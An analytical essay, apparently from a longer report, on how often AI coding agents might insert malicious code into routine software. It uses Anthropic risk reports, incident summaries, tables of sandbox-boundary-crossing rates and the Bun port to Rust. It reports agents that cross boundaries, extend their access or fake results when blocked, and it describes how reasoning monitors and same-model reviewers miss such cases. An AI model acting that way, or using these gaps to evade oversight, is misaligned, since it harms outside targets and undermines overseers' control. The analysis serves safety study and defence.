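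The argument that routine work carries the same danger depends on what happens when an agent gets stuck. Three of Anthropic's four incidents began when an agent got stuck. After about 1,800 actions without finding the secret, Claude Opus 4.7 turned to a real company with nearly the same name as its target. An internal research model lost access to its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target, then tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command didn't work. In the fourth incident, Mythos 5 chose its plan within about 70 of its 1,881 actions, and publishing the package may have been an intended solution to the challenge.

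Giving the agent an approved way to stop made a large difference. Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with new instructions saying it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Training seems to matter too. Anthropic had developed some impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it couldn't complete them, but left them out of Mythos 5's final training. The company now thinks this was a mistake and probably made the model's behaviour worse.

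Ordinary programming jobs can also be impossible. A test may need a password that the agent doesn't have, or a company's security settings may block a download that the job requires. Anthropic tested agents on such tasks in software engineering, data work and running computer systems. None of the tasks involved hacking, but the agent couldn't complete any without probing or breaking the boundary of its simulated test environment. The table compares the results with those from a simulated hacking challenge whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope.

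| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking challenge | Attempt to cross the boundary in ordinary technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Most of the models ignored boundaries fairly often in ordinary technical work, so this kind of behaviour doesn't require a hacking task. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the most likely to ignore boundaries, but by its own figures Sonnet 4.6 did so more often.

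The rank correlation between the two columns is zero. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary in ordinary work, but it took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking runs. This is weak evidence because there are only eight models and the two measures are quite different, and Anthropic cautions against ranking the models too precisely. Still, it does not support the assumption that a model's behaviour in hacking tests predicts how it will behave when it gets stuck on a form.

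The rates are also likely to be higher than in normal use. In the hacking challenge, the software that ran the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often comparable conditions arise in practice.

#### From crossing a boundary to writing malware

An agent that probes a boundary hasn't necessarily written malicious code. The chance that a routine job produces some by this route is the product of three others:

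P(malicious code) = P(blocked) × P(boundary crossed | blocked) × P(malicious code | boundary crossed)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one job in 100 contains a serious obstacle, that the agent crosses a boundary in one in ten of those, and that one crossing in 1,000 involves malicious code. Then one job in a million would involve malicious code. A company could estimate how often its agents meet serious obstacles from their logs. In Anthropic's tests, agents crossed the boundary 0 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the model, when that was the only way to finish. No published test has measured how often crossings involve malicious code in routine work.

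The third number also depends on whether we look beyond the delivered files. An agent might write a short script that takes a colleague's password, run it to get past an obstacle, and then deliver a clean form. The script would be malicious code, but someone who reviewed only the delivered files would never see it. Scripts of this kind seem more likely than a hidden function in the product, because the agent needs to get past the obstacle only once. An agent that only wants to finish has no reason to include the password function from the opening example, which would keep working long after the job was done.

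In some routine jobs, putting harmful code in the product itself could help an agent finish. For example, if a company's security scan keeps rejecting the agent's work, the agent could add code that disables or evades the scan. Whether that code was malicious would depend on what it let through. If the agent left an ordinary flaw in place to get the program accepted, the code would be vulnerable rather than malicious, like the certificate shortcut in Roesner and Kohno's experiment.

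Anthropic also scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests other than its hacking tests, and found no further incidents as serious as the four it had disclosed. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. The scan could therefore have missed malicious code that an agent wrote to a file without going online, as it usually would when hiding a function in a routine module.

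#### An experiment to separate the two explanations

A researcher could vary the hacking task and the obstacle separately to find out which matters more. Some agents would get a hacking challenge and others an ordinary programming job, and half of each group would face an obstacle that made the task impossible within its rules. The researcher would count only malicious code aimed at people or systems outside the task, because the hacking challenge involves attacking its target.

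| Task | Outside malicious code, if the hacking task is the cause | If the obstacle is the cause | If both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, solvable | Yes | No | No |
| Hacking, blocked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Routine, solvable | No | No | No |
| Routine, blocked | No | Yes | No |

The routine jobs in which the agent is blocked are the most relevant to whether models would insert malicious code into routine software. For example, a job might ask for a customer form and require every test to pass, when one test needs a key that belongs to another team. The agent could report the problem, fake the result or write code to steal the key. The researcher would need to examine every command the agent ran as well as the files it delivered. If 3,000 blocked jobs produced no malicious code, the rate for similar jobs would probably be below 0.1 percent.

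The jobs would also have to look real to the agent while being cut off from real systems. In every severely harmful run of Anthropic's simulated hacking challenge, the model correctly thought that at least part of the situation was fake. A familiar task in a copy of a working company's code base might contain fewer signs of being fake than a simulated internet.

Two further changes to the experiment would help explain any malicious code. The researcher could give some agents a working command for abandoning the job, which would show whether they wrote harmful code only when they had no other way to stop. For other agents, the researcher could make the tests easy to fake. If fake results then replaced malicious code in the blocked jobs, agents would be choosing the easiest way to finish. Companies that made their tests harder to cheat would then need to check that they weren't encouraging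 malicious code instead.

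## What the record of deployed models can show

Until someone runs that experiment on blocked jobs, the best evidence about routine work is the large amount of it that models have already done. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude now writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its own products. If models often put malware into such code, somebody should have found some by now. The strength of this argument from absence depends on how likely people are to notice a case, recognise it and report it.

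### The cases on record

The trader's emptied wallet, ROME's cryptocurrency mining and the dropper in the bug fix are among the closest documented cases as of October 2026. None of them is a confirmed case of a model inserting malicious code, unasked, during routine programming. ChatGPT probably found the scam address on the web, ROME was still in training, and the agent that wrote the dropper was doing a hacking exercise. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts doesn't settle whether models do this in customers' programming sessions, because the sources Anthropic names are tests, training runs and sub-agent logs.

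The number of confirmed public cases we should expect is a product:

expected reports = N × p × d × a × r

Here N is the number of jobs and p is the chance that a job produces malicious code. The other three are the chances that someone notices the code (d), that an investigator can trace it to the model (a), and that somebody publishes the result (r). As an invented example, suppose models have done a billion routine jobs and d, a and r are each one in ten.

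| Chance of malicious code per job | Cases | Expected reports | Chance of no report at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 0.01 | 99% |

On these assumptions, the absence of published cases would be very strong evidence against a rate of one in 100,000 jobs, but almost no evidence against a rate of one in 100 million. At a rate of one in a million, models would have written malicious code in a thousand jobs, and there would still be more than a one-in-three chance that nobody had published a case.

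How likely a case is to be noticed and traced also depends on the kind of code. The password function contacts a strange server every time someone logs in, so a company could discover it from its network logs. But an engineer who finds a deliberate flaw that looks like a bug will fix it without investigating where it came from. We would expect no reported cases of that kind of sabotage at almost any rate of occurrence, so the matched-task test is a better tool for detecting it.

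Researchers can also take a known security flaw from a public database, find the change that introduced it, and check whether the project's history names a model as the author. This method mostly measures vulnerable code, and a rising total may only mean that models are writing more. A useful comparison needs the number of flaws per line for both models and people. The count also misses model-written code that programmers paste in without crediting the model, and it attributes to the model any lines that a person added to the same change. Researchers could track malicious code in the same way, but somebody would first have to recognise it as malicious.

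### What a million clean sessions would rule out

A company that reviews sessions systematically can draw firmer conclusions than one that waits for reports. Suppose it checks n sessions and finds no malicious code. If each session independently has a chance p of containing some, and the review never misses any, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would be a one-in-twenty event:

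(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With a million sessions, the bound is about 3 per million. The true rate may be far lower, or zero.

Real reviews miss some malicious code. If the review catches one case in ten, it will find something in only p/10 of the sessions, and the bound rises to 30 per million. For a service that runs 100 million sessions, the bound would be 300 cases with a perfect review and 3,000 with this one. A company that reads only a tenth of its new code can't do much better, however careful its reviewers are, because a malicious function may need to appear only once.

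The catch rate is an estimate. If reviewers find 10 of 100 malicious functions that the company planted as a test, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 5 to 18 percent, which puts the upper bound between about 17 and 60 per million. The planted functions also have to resemble what a model would write, because reviewers who catch every textbook credential stealer may still miss a single wrong address.

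#### Failures that come in groups

The formula also assumes that sessions are independent, but several of the routes to malicious code would produce clusters of cases. A trigger word in a company's standing instructions would affect all of that company's sessions, and a bad module that an agent uses as a template would affect every module based on it.

Suppose the million clean sessions came from 1,000 companies, with 1,000 sessions each. If malicious code depends entirely on something about the company, so that either all of its sessions contain some or none do, the review has tested only 1,000 independent cases. The bound is then 3 companies in 1,000, or 3,000 sessions per million, which is a thousand times weaker than the simple calculation gives. Sampling a few sessions from each of many companies would give a much better bound than sampling many sessions from a few companies.

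Developers release new models every few months, and a million clean sessions with last year's model are evidence about this year's model only to the extent that the two are similar.

### The port of Bun

One large project has received unusually close inspection. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and its command-line tool gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought the company behind it in December 2025. In May 2026, Bun's creator used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it.

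The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, which wrote them down as a guide for the other agents. He tried the process on three files and then ran it on the whole codebase, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. The port took 11 days and about 50 automated workflows. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

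Nobody could have read the code at that speed. The finished change added more than a million lines, which would take one person 2,500 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. Sumner watched the workflows and read some of their output, but otherwise he relied on automated tests and on review by other copies of Claude. The tests came from Bun's existing test suite, which contains about a million individual checks and works for either language. For each piece of work, one copy of Claude wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults, and the code then went through a round of fixes. Each reviewer saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and was told to assume that the code was wrong.

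The reviewers caught many bugs. In one, the new code passed a block of memory to a library that would use it slightly later, then released the block immediately. The library would have used the memory after it had been released, then released it a second time. The code compiled cleanly and looked plausible.

Early on, the agents also damaged one another's work. Some ran version-control commands that set aside or discard unfinished changes while others were still working in the same files. Sumner stopped the process and banned those commands. The damage happened because the agents shared a workspace, and it benefited nobody.

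#### What later inspection found

More faults turned up after the agents had finished. Rust's compiler normally prevents programs from misusing memory, but programmers can mark parts of the code "unsafe" to switch off some of its checks. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (abhay-byte, 2026) reports that by 16 May somebody had filed a complaint about a function that the port presented as safe but that could leave the program pointing at memory it had already released. The proposed fix was to mark the function as unsafe. *2026 W20* (kt3k, 2026), a summary of that week's changes, describes a new automatic check for such errors and a serious memory fault that the developers repaired during the same work.

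Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), generated by an AI system on 21 May, covered the whole port. It concluded that developers could make about 9,300 unsafe places in the code safe, while about 4,000 would have to stay unsafe. It also listed faulty functions that the code treated as safe, and recommended fixing those first. In a later passage of his post, quoted on the blog skybrian, Sumner reports 11 rounds of security review by Anthropic's own review tool and says the team dealt with the findings.

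Prisma, which runs Bun in its hosting service, has also used the port and found that it behaved better than the previous stable release under the conditions the company cared about. Prisma added that people still needed to audit the unsafe code and review the translation. In July, Willison found the names of 563 Rust files from the port in his copy of Claude Code, so the code was probably already running on millions of devices.

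The faults these inspectors describe are memory errors, which anyone could exploit. Such errors follow naturally from translating code from a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and Bun had similar bugs before the port. By the three criteria of function, benefit and concealment, they are vulnerable code at worst. Bun's source code is public, and anyone who found a password stealer in it would have had a strong reason to report it.

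#### How much one project can prove

Bun's port from Zig to Rust is a good test in some ways, because the work was enormous and repetitive, and a port is easier to check than new software. In the trial run, the reviewers compared each Rust file with the Zig file it came from, where a function that contacted an unknown server would have had no counterpart.

Even if we treat the port as a million independent lines and assume that inspection would have revealed every malicious one, a clean result shows with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 3 per million lines. If the true rate were one in a million, the port would still have a 37 percent chance of being clean. The lines also weren't independent, because the agents followed one guide and one model family wrote the code.

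A related problem is that copies of the same model may miss the same malicious code when they review it. If each reviewer catches 90 percent of malicious functions and their mistakes are independent, two reviewers will both miss one function in 100. But if 5 percent of malicious functions have a form that no copy recognises, two reviewers with the same 90 percent catch rate will both miss about 5.3 in 100, and adding more copies can never bring the figure below 5. These numbers are invented and may understate the problem. If training had made the model malicious in coding work, the writer and the reviewers would have the same fault, and a reviewer might deliberately let a malicious function through. Sumner's reviewers were also looking for bugs, which isn't quite the same as looking for sabotage.

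A reviewing model with a separate context window hasn't read the writer's reasoning, so it can't pick up mistakes or excuses from it. But to cover blind spots that come from training, a company would need a model from another developer, a conventional scanning program or a person.

### What Anthropic says about ordinary use

A model's developer can observe far more of its work than any single project provides. Anthropic published several assessments in 2026, based partly on its experience of models in use. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible".

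That rating concerns catastrophes. Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its access to an organisation's systems in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic's concerns include hidden flaws in critical code, and one of the eight dangers it examines is a backdoor that would help a future misaligned model. A function that steals passwords from a medium-sized company's customers would do harm without affecting the rating, so "very low" can't be read as a rate of malicious code per job.

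#### Constant goals and occasional ones

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, also from February, draws the distinction that matters most for routine code, between coherent and context-dependent misalignment. A model with a coherent misaligned goal would pursue it across many kinds of work and try to hide it. When writing software, it might check every job for a chance to plant a backdoor. A model with context-dependent misalignment would adopt a dangerous goal only in limited situations, and elsewhere it would neither pursue the goal nor hide it.

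Anthropic considers it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 has a coherent harmful goal, partly because the company had not seen warning signs of one in earlier models. Customers had used those models widely, including for important work, so Anthropic would have expected such signs if one of the models had been pursuing a harmful goal. Anthropic also notes that its researchers found it hard to produce a coherently misaligned model even when they tried. For instance, the model that learned to cheat on programming tests misbehaved differently in different settings.

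Anthropic calls its case against context-dependent misalignment "somewhat weaker" than its case against misalignment that doesn't depend on context, because the weaker case relies more on which situations the company happened to test. The stronger case is less relevant here, since most routes to malicious code in routine work depend on context. A planted trigger, a scam-filled part of the training data and a job that can't be finished within the rules all make malicious code more likely only in some contexts.

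Anthropic also says that its argument from experience applies only to a new model that resembles an earlier one in training and isn't dramatically more capable. Poisoned data could change a model's behaviour even if nothing else in training changed. A model could also do nothing noticeable for months to avoid getting caught. Anthropic thinks this very unlikely at current levels of ability, because it would expect to see clumsier attempts first. It also says that it knows less about how other organisations use its models than about its own use.

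#### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, gave less weight to experience with previous models when assessing Claude Mythos Preview, because the new model was a bigger jump in ability than earlier releases had been. Anthropic also had less experience with the new model in outside use, since only a small group of customers had access to it. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

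In the same document, Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far but says it sometimes took worrying steps to get around an obstacle. During training, monitoring showed it trying to extend its access when something blocked it. Anthropic saw no clear case of deception or very surprising behaviour that wasn't roughly aimed at solving the task. This fits the pattern of an agent that breaks rules to finish its work and gives little support to the idea of a hidden plan. But the company found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Its checks had removed many training tasks that rewarded cheating but missed others.

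In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) and The Next Web report that it cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web adds that Anthropic thought its arguments would probably still support "very low", but raised the rating because it had become less certain. Senior people at the company had argued on both sides. Anthropic did not base the change on a discovery of malicious code in routine work.

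The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disputes the assumption that Anthropic would notice a problem, pointing out that the company learned of its models' break-ins only when it reviewed old transcripts. He also doubts that misbehaviour confined to some contexts is less dangerous, since a model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it.

One of Anthropic's arguments, as thezvi summarises it, is that a model would have to think about a catastrophic plan so much that monitoring would catch it at least once. If monitoring has a 10 percent chance of catching each attempt, it has an 88 percent chance of catching at least one of twenty. But a model needs to succeed only once to put a password stealer in a customer's software, and monitoring still has only a 10 percent chance of catching a single attempt.

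Monitoring can also fail without leaving a record. The Next Web describes a setting that turned off both the biological-weapons filters and the associated logging for about 133 million exchanges with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The filters had nothing to do with code, and Anthropic's later search found no clearly concerning misuse. But the lack of log entries during those eleven months was not evidence that no misuse had occurred, and Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that it has similar problems it doesn't know about.

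### METR's review

METR, an outside organisation, checked the February assessment of Opus 4.6. It saw the unredacted text and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, and that backdoors planted to help future models contributed little to that risk.

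METR was less satisfied with some of the reasoning. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, and METR rated its agreement with that claim as "uncertain". It worried mainly that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. METR also knew of some less serious misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's assessment hadn't caught, which suggested that there might be more. It also thought that Opus 4.6 might differ too much from its predecessor, Opus 4.5, for the earlier model's good behaviour to be strong evidence.

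METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That inference is reasonable because a catastrophe would be hard to miss. The lack of a major incident is much weaker evidence about malicious code in routine software. A few weeks is a short time for such code to come to light, and in the opening example the engineer found the password function only by chance.

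A lack of reported incidents can be weak evidence that none occurred. In January 2026, before METR's review, an early version of the same model carried out a break-in that Anthropic did not find until August. METR's statement about public use remains correct because the break-in happened before the public release. But the people with full access to the logs had missed a serious incident, and they missed it again in their first large search because they overlooked a set of transcripts.

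Almost everything the public knows about such cases comes from the AI companies, which hold the logs and decide what to search for and what to publish. Anthropic asked a copy of Mythos 5 to review its August assessment, and The Next Web reports that the model objected to the complete removal of one incident, which it described as among the most informative about alignment. Companies that buy software also have reason to keep quiet, because announcing that an AI system planted a backdoor would alarm their customers. The AI companies' control over what is published and the buyers' reluctance to report both lower the chance of publication in the formula for expected reports. METR's planned investigation, with access to transcripts and staff, should reduce dependence on Anthropic's own account, at least for the hacking tests.

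### What ordinary safeguards would catch

A company can protect itself without knowing how often models write malicious code. The precautions it already takes against dishonest employees and hacked packages also work on a model's code, because they depend on what the code does. Different precautions protect against different threats.

| Malicious code | Code review | Dependency checks | Restricted network access |
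|---|---|---|---|
| Function that sends passwords to an outside server | Likely to catch it, if someone reads that file | No help | Blocks the sending |
| Invented package name under which an attacker has uploaded malware | Easy to miss | Should catch it | Blocks it if only approved packages are available |
| Scammer's address in a connection the user asked for | Catches it only if the reviewer checks the address | No help | Blocks it unless someone approves the address |
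| Secret phrase that bypasses the login | Likely to catch it, if someone reads that file | No help | No help, because the intruder uses the normal login page |
| Deliberate flaw that looks like a bug | May find the flaw but not the motive | No help | Limits some of the damage |
| Script that the agent runs but doesn't deliver | Misses it | No help | Blocks it if it needs the internet |

Code review works best when reviewers focus on the lines where malicious code could do the most harm. A person can't read a million lines, but a simple program can list every line that opens a connection, runs a command, reads a password or changes a login check, and the person can read those. Repetitive code also makes anomalies easier to find. If 200 data-access modules have the same structure except that one contains an extra network call, comparing them will reveal it in seconds. If all 200 contain the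 call, the comparison will miss it, but the call will still appear in the list of lines that open connections.

Dependency checks compare each package with lists of approved or known malicious packages. Requiring packages to be a minimum age helps with new attacks. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour, so a company that refused packages less than a week old would not have installed it.

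A company has to restrict network access for both the agent and the finished program. Limits on the agent's environment stop it from downloading malware or attacking strangers while it works, and would have prevented both the AISI and the Anthropic incidents. The password function does nothing until the finished program is in use, so that program also needs a list of addresses it may contact. Neither limit is perfect. For example, if the list includes a service that accepts data from anyone, such as a code-sharing site, malicious code can send the passwords there.

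Logs of network traffic are useful even where the company blocks nothing. Unusual traffic alerted people to both ROME's mining and the AISI incident.

Automated monitors that read an agent's reasoning are newer, and their results are mixed. When Anthropic tested its monitors on transcripts of its incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A second kind, which reviews the written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written that everything was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. A list of permitted addresses would have stopped the upload regardless of the model's reasoning.
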